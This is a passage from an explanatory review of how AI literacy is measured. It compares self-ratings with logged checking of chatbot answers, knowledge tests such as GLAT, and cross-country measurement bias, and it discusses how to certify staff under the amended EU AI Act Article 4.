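That result doesn't rule out a relation. Each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with an estimated increase of 0.58 in the log-odds of visiting an ordinary website, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to 1.5. Trust in chatbots was a far better predictor, with an estimate of −2.7. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. But participants rated their trust after the task, so those who had looked elsewhere and found mistakes in the chatbot's answers may have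 lowered their ratings.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 50 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in self-rated literacy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that more literate people check no more often than others but are better at judging what they find. If so, a questionnaire score could predict correct answers without predicting checking, which is another reason not to read Lau and colleagues' accuracy result as evidence of checking.

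After the task, participants also explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers sorted these answers into three groups, so the answers can be compared roughly with the log.

| Checking | People's own descriptions | Logged visits to ordinary websites |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 33 | 82 |
| In some cases | 115 | 54 |
| Never, or not mentioned | 51 | 63 |

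Yazan and colleagues write that the two sets of groups align, but the group sizes are quite different. Most people said they check when something about an answer calls for it, while in the log most people checked everything or nothing. Perhaps they see themselves as more selective than they are. The choice of questions could also explain the difference, because the researchers picked ones on which chatbots often fail, and someone who truthfully reports checking only difficult answers could have checked all six. The figures are also group totals, so they don't show how any one person's account compares with that person's log.

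People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not, perhaps because the questions had conflicting answers online.

### False answers about videos

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about short news and history videos. Some participants had only the videos. Others also had an AI assistant to answer questions about the videos, and for one group the assistant gave plausible false answers in the last of three rounds. The researchers measured checking by recording whether a participant had watched more than half of the segment that contained the answer.

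People rarely asked the assistant and then watched the segment. They did so for 7.9 percent of answers about videos under a minute long and 9.9 percent of answers about longer ones when the assistant was helpful, and for about 16 and 14 percent when it was deceiving. These are shares of all answers, including those from people who watched the video without asking the assistant and so had no AI output to check. But for the longer videos, participants accepted the assistant's false answers without looking at the source in up to 51.3 percent of cases.

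In the round with false answers, people who hadn't watched the segment got about 20 percent of the questions right, but their confidence stayed close to the average of 4.5 out of 5. If they were asked afterwards whether they are careful with AI, they would have no experience of failure to base their answer on.

People checked more often when the answers were false, which suggests that some noticed something odd and went to look. That would fit the finding on doubt by Knor and colleagues. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. The wrong answers in that experiment were the most common misleading ones on the web, so they may have seemed less suspicious.

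Møller and colleagues used an exit survey to ask about familiarity with AI and trust in it. Their models of accuracy and confidence include neither, and they report no test of whether familiarity predicted who watched the source.

Participants in the browser experiment checked several times as often as those in the video experiment. The browser group faced hard questions, had a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot and knew that an extension was logging their visits. The video group had easy factual questions and could use the assistant to answer them quickly instead of watching a video. We can't infer a person's general habit of checking from their rate in one such setting.

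### Health claims and chat histories

Paying people for accurate answers doesn't necessarily make them check more. In *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*, Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026) asked 1,843 people to judge whether health statements were true. Participants could look things up, and the researchers inferred how much they did from indirect behavioural signs. In one condition, accurate answers earned a reward, but this increased neither checking nor accuracy.

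People who put more effort into checking were more accurate. Media professionals benefited more than laypeople, and the results for medical professionals were inconsistent. Knowing how to check seemed to help more reliably than knowing the subject. The statements in the study were not AI outputs, and its summary doesn't report how often people checked or any result for self-rated literacy. The study supports the idea that checking improves accuracy, but the summary gives no evidence on whether people describe their checking truthfully.

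Chat histories record what people do outside experiments. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyses 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used an AI model to mark which of 11 behaviours, including checking facts, appeared in each conversation. In the 1,209 conversations that produced code, documents or other finished outputs, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in the rest, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

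The lower figure for finished outputs might mean that people check them less, since a polished document may make them less suspicious, or that they check just as much but outside the conversation. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a writer can show the draft to a colleague. Anthropic itself raises the possibility of outside checks, and many of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey described them.

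The sample excludes short exchanges, in which a user takes the first answer and leaves, so it probably omits many unchecked answers. Anthropic had no questionnaire scores for these users, and nobody has tested whether those who checked facts in the chat would call themselves careful.

### Checks that leave no trace

Direct observation can record some of what a log leaves out. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, sharing their screen and thinking aloud, and then gave an interview. The team told participants the study was about looking for information and did not mention its interest in verification.

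Participants described verification as central to academic rigour, but six put it off until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or similar work. A half-hour log would record them as not checking, which would be unfair if they went back to the claims later. If they forgot, they were less careful than their answers suggested. The team didn't follow up with them, so it isn't known which happened.

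Six participants reported inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One noticed the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model and moved on because "it kind of doesn't matter". This may well have been a reasonable decision about a side issue, and the same person checked details of the dataset the task was about. Another participant looked up one quotation, found it accurate and accepted the next two without checking them.

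All 16 participants compared the chatbot's answers with what they already knew. They sometimes opened the source when the two didn't match, and sometimes accepted an answer because they recognized an author or concept. A browser extension can't record this kind of comparison, so someone could honestly report checking often and still have an empty log.

Whether comparing an answer with memory should count as checking depends on how good the memory is. In the browser experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. One of its false answers was that mosquitoes are the "man-eating animal" responsible for the most deaths. Mosquitoes don't eat people, and the correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India. But most people have heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, so a quick comparison with memory could easily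 confirm the mistake.

A researcher could look for these hidden checks by interrupting people after some of their answers and asking what they had just compared the answer with. Their replies would also be self-reports, but about something they did a few seconds earlier. The question would remind people to check, so the researcher would have to ask it rarely, and only after people had committed to an answer.

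### The effect of being watched

People may check more when they know someone is recording them. In the browser experiment, participants had to install the extension themselves, and it showed them which addresses it had tracked. Every question page also had a web search button, which Yazan and colleagues included partly to encourage fact-checking. Both features probably raised the rate of checking.

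The extension also affected who took part. Most people who started the survey gave up after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension. Those who stayed may be unusually relaxed about privacy or unusually keen to cooperate. Participants could also delete addresses from the log or search in another browser window, so some who appeared not to check AI outputs may have done so.

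The researchers then excluded some of the people most likely not to have checked. Of the 231 people who finished, they removed those who failed most of the attention checks, those who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, and those who gave nearly identical ratings throughout without using any source. Such rules are normally used to screen out people who click through a survey for the money, but someone who relied completely on the chatbot might also agree with it quickly every time. If none of the 32 excluded people checked anything, including them would raise the share who never opened an ordinary website from 32 to 41 percent.

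Pew's panel members had also agreed to tracking, but they browsed as usual for a month, with no questions to answer and no button prompting them to check. Pew's figures are therefore a better guide to everyday clicking, although they show much less about why people clicked. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and whether participants missed an error.

A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers would give people Lau and colleagues' verification items, wait a few weeks so the questions were less fresh in their minds, and then log their ordinary AI use for a month with their consent. They would measure the share of factual answers after which each person opened a source or searched for the claim, separately for important and trivial questions. If the true correlation between this share and the questionnaire scores were only .15, about what Lau and colleagues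 found between two self-reports, the study would need around 350 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

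## What do the scores predict, and can groups be compared?

A score that measures knowledge poorly can still be useful if it predicts how well people work with AI, or how much they use or trust it. Self-ratings and knowledge tests seem to predict some of these outcomes in opposite directions.

### A test and a self-rating on the same task

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) compared a knowledge test with a self-rating to see which better predicted how well students worked with a chatbot. For the knowledge test, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, tried them on 200 students and dropped five that did not separate strong from weak test takers well enough. Another 355 students took the remaining 20, which had an alpha of .80. The test is most precise for people somewhat below average, so it is better at finding students who need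 help than at ranking experts.

In one of the questions about checking, an AI tool has summarised a research paper, and students choose whether to accept the summary, ask for more details, ask a second AI tool or compare the summary with the paper. In the trial, 72 percent chose the right answer.

For the comparison, 83 students with medical, healthcare and nursing backgrounds took GLAT and filled in the ChatGPT Literacy Scale, a self-report questionnaire. They then studied charts of how two nurses had worked in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about them and answered six multiple-choice questions. They did this once alone, and once with new data and help from a GPT-4o chatbot.

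The team used regression, which estimates how each predictor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. They controlled for students' scores on a short chart-reading test and on the unaided task. The intervals below are calculated from the published statistics.

| Predictor | Change in AI-assisted score, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the predictor | 95% interval |
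|---|---|---|
| GLAT | +0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| ChatGPT Literacy Scale | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Chart reading | +0.32 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
| Unaided score | +0.10 | −0.12 to 0.31 |

GLAT significantly predicted performance, but the self-rating did not. That alone doesn't show that GLAT was the better predictor, but the two results are 0.38 apart, probably more than twice the standard error of the difference, so GLAT's advantage is unlikely to be pure chance. The advantage is small, however. GLAT explained about 4 percent of the variation in scores beyond what the other three predictors explained, roughly half as much as the chart-reading test did.

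The unaided score hardly predicted the AI-assisted score, even though the two tasks were nearly the same, perhaps because six questions give a noisy result. This made it a weak control for general ability, so skill at taking tests may account for part of GLAT's advantage. To rule this out, the team would have to show that GLAT predicts AI-assisted work better than unaided work. Jin and colleagues write that improving students' literacy has a direct effect on how well they use AI, but they did not try to improve anyone's literacy. Their 83 students were also paid volunteers from related fields who did only one kind of task.

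*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) uses GLAT instead of a self-report scale because the test measures knowledge and judgement that people demonstrate. The score also corrects for guessing. In the usual version of this correction, a wrong answer to a four-option question subtracts a third of a point, so someone who guesses at random on all 20 questions can expect 5 right, 15 wrong and a score of 0.

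### Do people who know less about AI use it more?

In the seven studies of *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives of a European insurance company whom they would target with AI products, all 36 chose customers with higher AI literacy.

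Six of the seven studies used knowledge tests. Tully and colleagues wrote one test of 25 questions and had Claude and ChatGPT write another, with one question for each of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies. In a sample question, people choose which of four terms, including Python and HTML, is a language used to code a robot. "Receptivity" meant something different from study to study. The correlations below are derived from the published statistics.

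| Study | People | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement that AI products are useful and trustworthy | −.07 |
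| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −.19 |

All five correlations are negative, but the one for general opinions of AI products is close to zero. The strongest is for choosing between AI and a human for tasks such as inventing a funny story or planning a date.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem without feeling anything may be astonished by the result and so want to use the program. People with lower test scores agreed more that AI "seems magical" and reported more awe. They also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so a higher opinion of its abilities or less worry about it can't explain why they were more receptive.

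Participants gave these ratings in the same sitting as they answered the receptivity questions, so the ratings can't show that a sense of magic comes before receptivity. The seventh study is better evidence. Some of its 1,006 participants rated tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others rated tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task and 0.08 points higher for the second. People who know more about AI therefore seem to be choosier about what they want it to do, not opposed to it in general.

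### A reanalysis, and a problem with random answers

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from Study 3, which measured past behaviour rather than preferences. The negative link between knowledge and overall use remained under four statistical methods, but it was much less consistent when Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps.

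For the other four kinds of tool, the odds that someone had used a given one were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in tested literacy. In the model, the estimated probability of never having used one was 50 percent for people two standard deviations below the average in literacy and 82 percent for people two above. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27 to 35 percent, and the relation was not statistically significant until the original study's control variables, which included people's readiness to adopt new technology, were added. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people with lower scores had tried a wider range of AI products, which is a narrower claim than that they are more receptive to AI in general.

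Careless answers could also produce this pattern. For each of the less common tools, 65 to 78 percent of participants had never used it, so anyone who ticked boxes at random would look like an unusually heavy user and would also fail the test.

A few participants answering at random could produce a negative correlation between knowledge and use. Suppose 8 of the 401 did so. With four options per question, they would get about 4 of the 17 questions right, while the sample averaged 12.5. On the five-point scale of use, they would average 3, while the sample averaged about 1.8. Even if knowledge and use were unrelated among everyone else, these eight people would produce a correlation of about −.12. About 19 such people would produce the full observed correlation of −.28.

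Tully and colleagues screened participants with an attention check at the start. In Study 6 they also removed people who failed a check at the end or admitted to answering randomly, and the correlation was still −.19. Random answers may therefore exaggerate the link, but they probably don't explain all of it.

### Knowledge and trust

The test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues separates kinds of knowledge about AI. Verí reports that people who did better on its epistemic questions, about how to judge what AI produces, trusted generative AI less, as did people who did better on its questions about society. In *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, Klein-Avraham and colleagues trace the relation between knowledge and trust to these two kinds of knowledge, a pattern that a single total score would have hidden.

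Someone who knows a chatbot can invent references may well trust it less, but distrust could also raise test scores. If the right answer to a question about AI and society is usually that AI causes a problem, a suspicious person will often pick it without knowing much. This could affect a GLAT question on whether society should restrict what generative AI produces. Two answers begin with yes and two with no, and the correct one is presumably that restrictions prevent harmful or misleading content. Someone who knows the technology well but opposes restrictions would lose a mark for a political opinion.

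How knowledge relates to trust also seems to depend on the stakes. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries. Those with more statistical literacy (the ability to understand and judge statistical results) trusted algorithms less in high-stakes decisions but more in low-stakes situations with familiar algorithms. Statistical literacy differs from AI literacy, but the pattern resembles the choosiness in Tully and colleagues' seventh study.

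Participants in the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues were more likely to look elsewhere when they trusted chatbots less. If knowledge lowers trust, it might therefore also make people check more. Researchers would have to measure knowledge, trust and checking in the same people to test this.

### Confidence points the other way

People who rate their own literacy higher tend to use AI more and have a better opinion of it. In Koch and colleagues' samples, self-rated literacy correlated at .49 with how often people used AI and at .55 with a positive attitude toward it. By contrast, tested literacy correlated at −.28 with use in Tully and colleagues' Study 3.

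Both results can be true because self-ratings and test scores are so weakly related. In a single group of people, confidence could correlate with use at .49 and knowledge with use at −.28. But the actual figures come from different people, countries and lists of tools, so they suggest this contrast but don't yet demonstrate it. Chiara Longoni, one of the researchers behind the seven studies, said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025) that the team has no data on how much its participants thought they knew.

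Much of the research on adoption predicts a positive link between AI literacy and acceptance of AI. *Extending the UTAUT model to explore the acceptance and use* argues that people who are confident in their ability to use and understand generative AI are more likely to find it reliable and so trust it more. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* cites several studies in which AI literacy was associated with acceptance and use of AI tools in education. These results contradict Tully and colleagues' findings only if the studies measured literacy with a test.

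If students rate their own "AI literacy", a survey finding that those with higher scores use chatbots more shows only that confident students use them more. A university could not conclude from this that a course on AI would increase use. A course that taught students how chatbots make mistakes could raise their knowledge, leave their confidence unchanged and lower their trust. Nor could a regulator conclude that education makes people gullible because self-rated literacy goes with trust.

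Even a knowledge test would not show how the course would affect students' use of AI. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew without teaching them anything, so their results can't show that learning about AI makes people less inclined to use it. To test that, researchers would have to assign some students to the course at random and compare their later use of AI with that of the other students.

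### Age, education and gender

Differences between groups can also depend on how researchers measure literacy. Gran and colleagues found in a Norwegian survey that men, younger people and people with more education rated themselves as more familiar with algorithms.

Group differences in tested knowledge don't always match those in self-ratings. In Tully and colleagues' Study 3, knowledge was unrelated to age (r = .06) and income (r = .03), but men scored higher than women (r = .21), by about one question out of 17. A self-rated gap between young and old could therefore reflect confidence more than knowledge, but the Norwegian survey and Study 3 differ too much to establish this. The Norwegian survey was about algorithms, while Study 3 tested knowledge of AI. Study 3's participants were also people who do paid tasks online, and older people who do that probably know more about technology than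 others their age.

A representative survey avoids that last problem. *Disentangling the role of algorithm awareness and knowledge in digital inequalities* (2024) reports face-to-face interviews with 802 internet users in Slovenia, who answered a short version of Dogruel's test. Depending on the question, 39 to 64 percent answered correctly about where algorithms operate, and 8 to 52 percent about how they work. People with better internet skills did better on both parts, while those with more ways of getting online did better only on awareness. People who knew more about algorithms also used the internet for a wider range of purposes.

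Age, education and income changed the strength of some of these relations. For example, skills might be more strongly related to knowledge among older people than among younger people, even if both groups had the same average score.

Cotter and Reisdorf (2020) studied what US internet users understood about the algorithms behind Google Search. According to *Disentangling the role of algorithm awareness and knowledge in digital inequalities*, understanding was higher among people who rated their own internet skills higher and among those who used the internet more often and for more purposes. It also varied with demographic and economic background. Self-ratings did correlate with knowledge in this case, perhaps because people get more feedback on whether they can find things online than on whether they understand AI.

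Confidence can affect test scores too. The Slovenian test used true-or-false statements and scored "I do not know" as wrong. Suppose two people each know two of the four answers on one part of the test. The first answers "I do not know" to the other two and scores 2. The second guesses and scores 3 on average. If men guess more readily than women, men will score higher on average even when they know the same amount.

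### Equal knowledge, unequal answers

Researchers can compare groups fairly only if the measure has measurement invariance, so that equal levels give equal expected scores in every group. For a self-rating item, the usual model is

expected answer = intercept + loading × underlying level

An item's loading shows how strongly answers to it follow the underlying quality, and its intercept shows how high people answer at a given level of that quality. To check invariance, researchers test whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal. Equal loadings are enough for comparing correlations between groups, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

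Two groups with exactly the same knowledge can show a statistically significant gap in self-rated AI literacy. With 200 people in each group, people in the first might rate themselves 4 on average, while people in the second, who are used to speaking well of themselves, give ratings half a point higher on every item. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference is five times its standard error, well above the usual threshold for significance. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain.

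The usual checks could miss this error. If the second group rated itself half a point higher on only one item out of five, that item would stand out. But if all the items have equal loadings and shift together, the answers look the same as if the second group really knew more. To tell higher self-ratings from greater knowledge, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a knowledge test or ratings of an imaginary person.

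### Item bias in three countries

Hornberger and colleagues provided some of the cross-cultural evidence that Lintner had found missing. They looked for *differential item functioning* among the 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which occurs when students of equal ability have different chances of getting an item right because of the group they belong to.

The researchers first estimated each student's ability, θ, from the answers to the whole test, using item response theory. For each item, they then used a model of this form:

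log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂G + b₃θG

G marks the student's country. Comparing three countries takes two such markers, which are interpreted in the same way. If the item is fair, ability accounts for all the differences between countries, and b₂ and b₃ are 0. If only b₂ is not 0, the item is easier in one country at every level of ability. If b₃ is not 0, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

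With so many students, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore flagged an item only if adding students' country to the model improved its fit by at least .035, on a scale similar to the share of variation explained. They removed the two of 30 items that met this threshold. An item on how AI systems represent knowledge was easier for German students (.047), and one on ethical principles was easier for British and American students (.055). When they repeated the analysis for gender, with 1,427 male and female students, they flagged no items.

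A flagged item can still be a good question. British and American students also said their courses had more to do with ethics, so they may have known more about the subject. Removing the item made total scores easier to compare, but it also removed a small part of the real knowledge the test measured.

After the removal, and with controls for age, gender, degree, parents' education and subject, German students still scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than British students and 0.7 higher than American students. Part of the reason may be that more German students had taken a course on AI (26.5 percent, compared with 15.8 percent of British and 14.0 percent of American students). The translation may also have contributed, since the team wrote the test in German. If every question became slightly harder in English, the analysis could not have detected it, because it compares each item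 with the rest of the test.

German students rated their own ability with AI lower than both other groups did. The researchers checked that the self-rating items fitted their statistical model, but they report no analysis of country bias in these items, as they do for the test. American students may really feel more confident, or they may be more willing to choose the top ratings on a five-point scale.

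Tully and colleagues' first study, which compared 27 countries, has the same problem on a larger scale. In countries with more AI "talent", fewer people agreed with four favourable statements about AI. When one country's talent score was twice another's, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average, or 4 after controlling for human development. But for all four statements, agreeing counted as being receptive to AI, so countries where people readily agree with any statement would look more receptive. The talent score also came from sources such as AI job titles, online programming activity and coursework, which reflect a country's specialists more than the people who answered the survey.

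In the student study, German students had the highest test scores and the most positive attitudes to AI. Forty-four percent of them used AI often or very often in their studies, compared with 33 percent in Britain and 30 percent in the United States. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, and comparing them doesn't show whether the best-informed students within each country were the keenest users.

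## When is self-report good enough?

Self-report is good enough for a newspaper that wants to report how well informed people feel about AI, but not for an employer deciding whom to trust with AI-written contracts. Testing researchers explain the difference with a principle associated with Samuel Messick and Michael Kane: validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the questionnaire. Whether the AILS is valid therefore depends on how the result will be used.

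Kane's method is to write out every claim that leads from an answer to a decision, then look for evidence on the weakest one. Suppose a manager lets an employee send AI-written reports to clients because she strongly agreed with "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear". The manager is assuming that:

- her answer reflects how she sees herself
- she would answer much the same next week
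- she does check AI content often
- her checks are good enough to catch the mistakes that matter to clients.

The retest correlations for Lau and colleagues' verification items, .66 and .75, are some evidence that her answer is stable. There is hardly any evidence that she really checks, and none of it concerns client reports. The manager needs all four claims to be true, but a newspaper reporting how careful people believe they are needs only the claims about self-image and stability.

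| Use of the score | What it has to show | Is a self-rating enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing public confidence | How informed or careful people feel | Yes |
| Explaining attitudes in a survey | The quality named in the explanation | Yes for confidence, no for knowledge |
| Evaluating a course | A change in what learners know or do | Only for changes in confidence |
| Certifying staff | That each person can do the job | No |
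| Comparing countries | Differences that don't come from language or habits of answering | Rarely |

### Confidence and attitudes

Verí recommends self-report for measuring confidence, perceived capability, trust, dependency or reported practice. In 2018, 40.6 percent of the Norwegians surveyed by Gran and colleagues reported no familiarity with algorithms. A ministry could use that figure to estimate how many people would feel lost reading a leaflet about recommendation systems, but it could not conclude from it that 40.6 percent of Norwegians did not know algorithms were choosing their content.

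Some faults of self-ratings don't matter when the aim is to measure confidence. If fewer people each year agree that they can keep up with innovations in AI, this may be because there is more to keep up with. Their confidence would really have fallen, but a researcher who used the ratings to measure skill would wrongly conclude that people were becoming less skilled.

Most research on students' AI literacy relates literacy scores to other variables, often attitudes or the intention to use AI. This was true of 26 of the 39 studies in the scoping review *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education*. A self-rating suits this purpose if the theory is that confident people are more willing to try new tools. Researchers then only have to call the score "perceived AI literacy" and avoid concluding that knowledge has the same effect.

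A self-rating does much more harm when researchers use it to hold knowledge constant. Suppose that education correlates with knowledge of AI at .5, that knowledge correlates with trust in AI at −.5, and that education has no other connection with trust. Education and trust will then correlate at .5 × −.5, or −.25. To see whether the relation remains among people with equal knowledge, researchers compute a partial correlation:

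r(ET·K) = (r(ET) − r(EK) × r(TK)) / √((1 − r(EK)²)(1 − r(TK)²))

Here E is education, T is trust and K is the measure of knowledge. With a perfect measure, the numerator is −.25 − (.5 × −.5), which is 0, so the researchers correctly find that education matters only through knowledge. Suppose instead that K is a self-rating that correlates with knowledge at .05 and is otherwise unrelated to education and trust. It then correlates with education at only .025 and with trust at −.025, and the partial correlation stays at −.25. Even if the self-rating correlates with knowledge at .21, the partial correlation is still −.24. A paper using either self-rating would report an effect of education "controlling for AI literacy", although the control removed almost none of the influence of knowledge.

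### Why a good course can lower self-ratings

Before taking a course on AI, Ines thinks of AI as chatbots and rates her understanding of it at 5 out of 7. The course covers training data, testing and how models fail. By the end she can solve exercises that would have baffled her at the start, but she has also learned how much she still doesn't know, so she rates her understanding at 4. Comparing the two ratings would wrongly suggest that the course had reduced her understanding.

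A response shift is a change in the standard people use to rate themselves. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, a study of 295 Japanese students, mentions that a practical exam might lead students to rate themselves lower simply by making them aware of how much they could still grow. A poor course could also inflate everyone's ratings by repeating "supervised learning" until the phrase sounds familiar, without teaching them what it means.

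One remedy is to have learners rate themselves twice after the course, once as they are now and once as they think they were before, using the same standard for both. Researchers call the second rating a retrospective pre-test or "then-test". If Ines also gave a rating at the start, there are three ratings to compare.

| Rating | Ines's answer |
|---|---|
| Before the course, given at the time | 5 |
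| Before the course, looking back | 2 |
| After the course | 4 |

The conventional estimate of her progress is 4 − 5 = −1. The response shift, calculated as in *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, is the difference between her two ratings of her starting point, 5 − 2 = 3. Using her retrospective rating as the baseline, she gained 4 − 2 = 2 points.

That gain of 2 is believable only if Ines remembers how little she knew. The Japanese study lists poor memory as a limitation, along with the wish to be a good participant, since people asked about a course tend to assume they learned something. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, add effort justification. Someone who has spent six weeks on a course would like to think it was worth the effort, and so may remember starting lower than they did. These motives would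 exaggerate the gain, while a response shift usually hides it. A learner who made no progress but wanted to be kind to the teacher could give the same three answers as Ines.

A comparison group would help to estimate the exaggeration. The organisers could ask people on an unrelated course, such as accounting, to rate their understanding of AI now and as it was six weeks ago. If that group also reported a gain of one point, at least half of Ines's two-point gain would be doubtful.

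Backward-looking ratings are more useful for finding the weak parts of a course than for proving that it worked. Schiekirka and colleagues collected ratings on 33 objectives in a module on the heart and lungs, and consider comparing such ratings a valid way to find strengths and shortcomings in a curriculum. If students exaggerate their progress by about the same amount on every objective, the differences between objectives stay about the same. If students in an AI course report gaining 2.5 points on writing prompts and 0.4 on training data, their teacher has good reason to review the lessons on training data.

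Self-report items need specific wording to work. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence* found that 18 of 27 studies of training programmes had measured how confident or comfortable people felt doing certain tasks, and that many studies used "confidence" and "competence" interchangeably. It recommends statements about particular, observable outcomes. "I can explain why developers test a model on data it has not learned from" follows this advice better than "I understand AI", though a learner can still be wrong about either.

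A course needs a scored test to show that learners know more. *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students* (Finney, Mehou and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of a seven-hour AI course at a Hong Kong university. Students answered about 45 percent of 14 questions correctly before the course and about 61 percent after it, a gain of roughly two questions. The test's reliability was .66, which is too low for grading a student but less of a problem for a class average. A group that took the test twice without the course would show how much of the gain came from practice with the test.

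Finney and colleagues used a test to find out whether students needed a course. They gave GLAT to incoming students at two American universities and analysed the answers of 3,709 at Auburn and 3,037 at James Madison. The average score was 63 percent at Auburn and 54 percent at James Madison. After adjusting for blind guessing, this means students knew about 51 and 39 percent of the answers. Results hardly differed between groups, such as students of different subjects, which supports teaching everyone rather than a few departments.

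A confidence survey could have led the universities to the opposite decision, because the American students in Hornberger and colleagues' study were more confident than the German students, who knew more. GLAT also had a weakness, because Auburn's students took the test at home without supervision. The result did not affect their grades, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to try hard.

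Knowledge tests are still unusual in this kind of work. Of the 39 studies in the scoping review, six evaluated a course or other intervention. Thirty-eight of the 39 used some form of self-assessment, and only five used a knowledge test.

### Certifying staff

Self-report is least suited to certification. Each person's score has to be right, so errors don't cancel out as they do in an average, and respondents benefit from scoring high. An employee who needs a certificate to keep using a tool will soon realize that agreeing with "I often check AI content" raises their score.

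Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff's AI literacy, which briefly seemed to give employers a reason to certify everyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that article in July 2026. The change was due to take effect on 27 July, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

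Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must consider these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which they will use the systems, and the people affected. But organisations do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers justified this by saying that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

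Article 4 doesn't require employers to obtain a certificate for each employee or to use a particular test or questionnaire. A self-rating survey could reasonably help with planning, for example by showing that the finance department feels unprepared for its new software. It is weaker evidence of what employees already know, which the employer also has to consider, and it can't show that the training worked. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it, must recommend common objectives. If those objectives describe what staff should be able to do, employers will need a way to find out whether staff can do it.

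Some employers need to know how carefully their staff use AI, whatever the law requires, because a careless user could delete a customer's records. Verí proposes a four-layer assessment for these employers, with a separate result for each layer.

| Layer | Suggested measure |
|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | AICOS-S, or GLAT for generative AI |
| Judging what AI claims | Lau and colleagues' scale or AILIS, with a short verification task where the job calls for demonstrated skill |
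| Relying on AI | Hou and colleagues' questionnaire, straight after a realistic task |
| Controlling an AI agent | A practical challenge based on the person's job |

In the practical challenge, a programmer might have to decide how much access to give an AI agent, review its plan before it changes anything, and ask for evidence that its tests ran. Verí suggests changing a fact halfway through to see whether the programmer notices that the plan no longer fits. No instrument in Verí's review covers all of these decisions. The closest precedent is a robotics course for the US Navy, where a task modelled on the job revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did.

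Verí also suggests setting a separate pass mark for each layer instead of one for the total. An employee might score 95, 90 and 85 on the first three layers but 20 on the practical challenge, because she gave the agent permission to change files when it only needed to read them. Her average of 72.5 would pass if the overall mark were 70, but she would fail if each layer had its own minimum.

Gates can also exclude competent people. If each of four gates wrongly failed 10 percent of competent people, and the errors were independent, 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) would fail at least one. Employers could lower the thresholds, but more incompetent people would then pass.

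Verí says that nobody has tested the battery, the gates or the thresholds, and that the AICOS-S norms, which come from German-speaking adults, can't serve as a pass mark in another country without local evidence. The design also reintroduces self-report in two layers, where employees would have the same reason as before to overrate themselves. The verification task should therefore be compulsory whenever a job depends on the result. Verí's plan for testing such measures includes examining people's work 30 and 60 days later for unsupported claims, unauthorised actions and rework, which would be far better evidence than their satisfaction at the end of the course.

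### Comparing countries: PISA 2029

People in different countries can differ in how they describe themselves, so self-ratings are a poor basis for comparing countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is building its new international measure mainly around a test.

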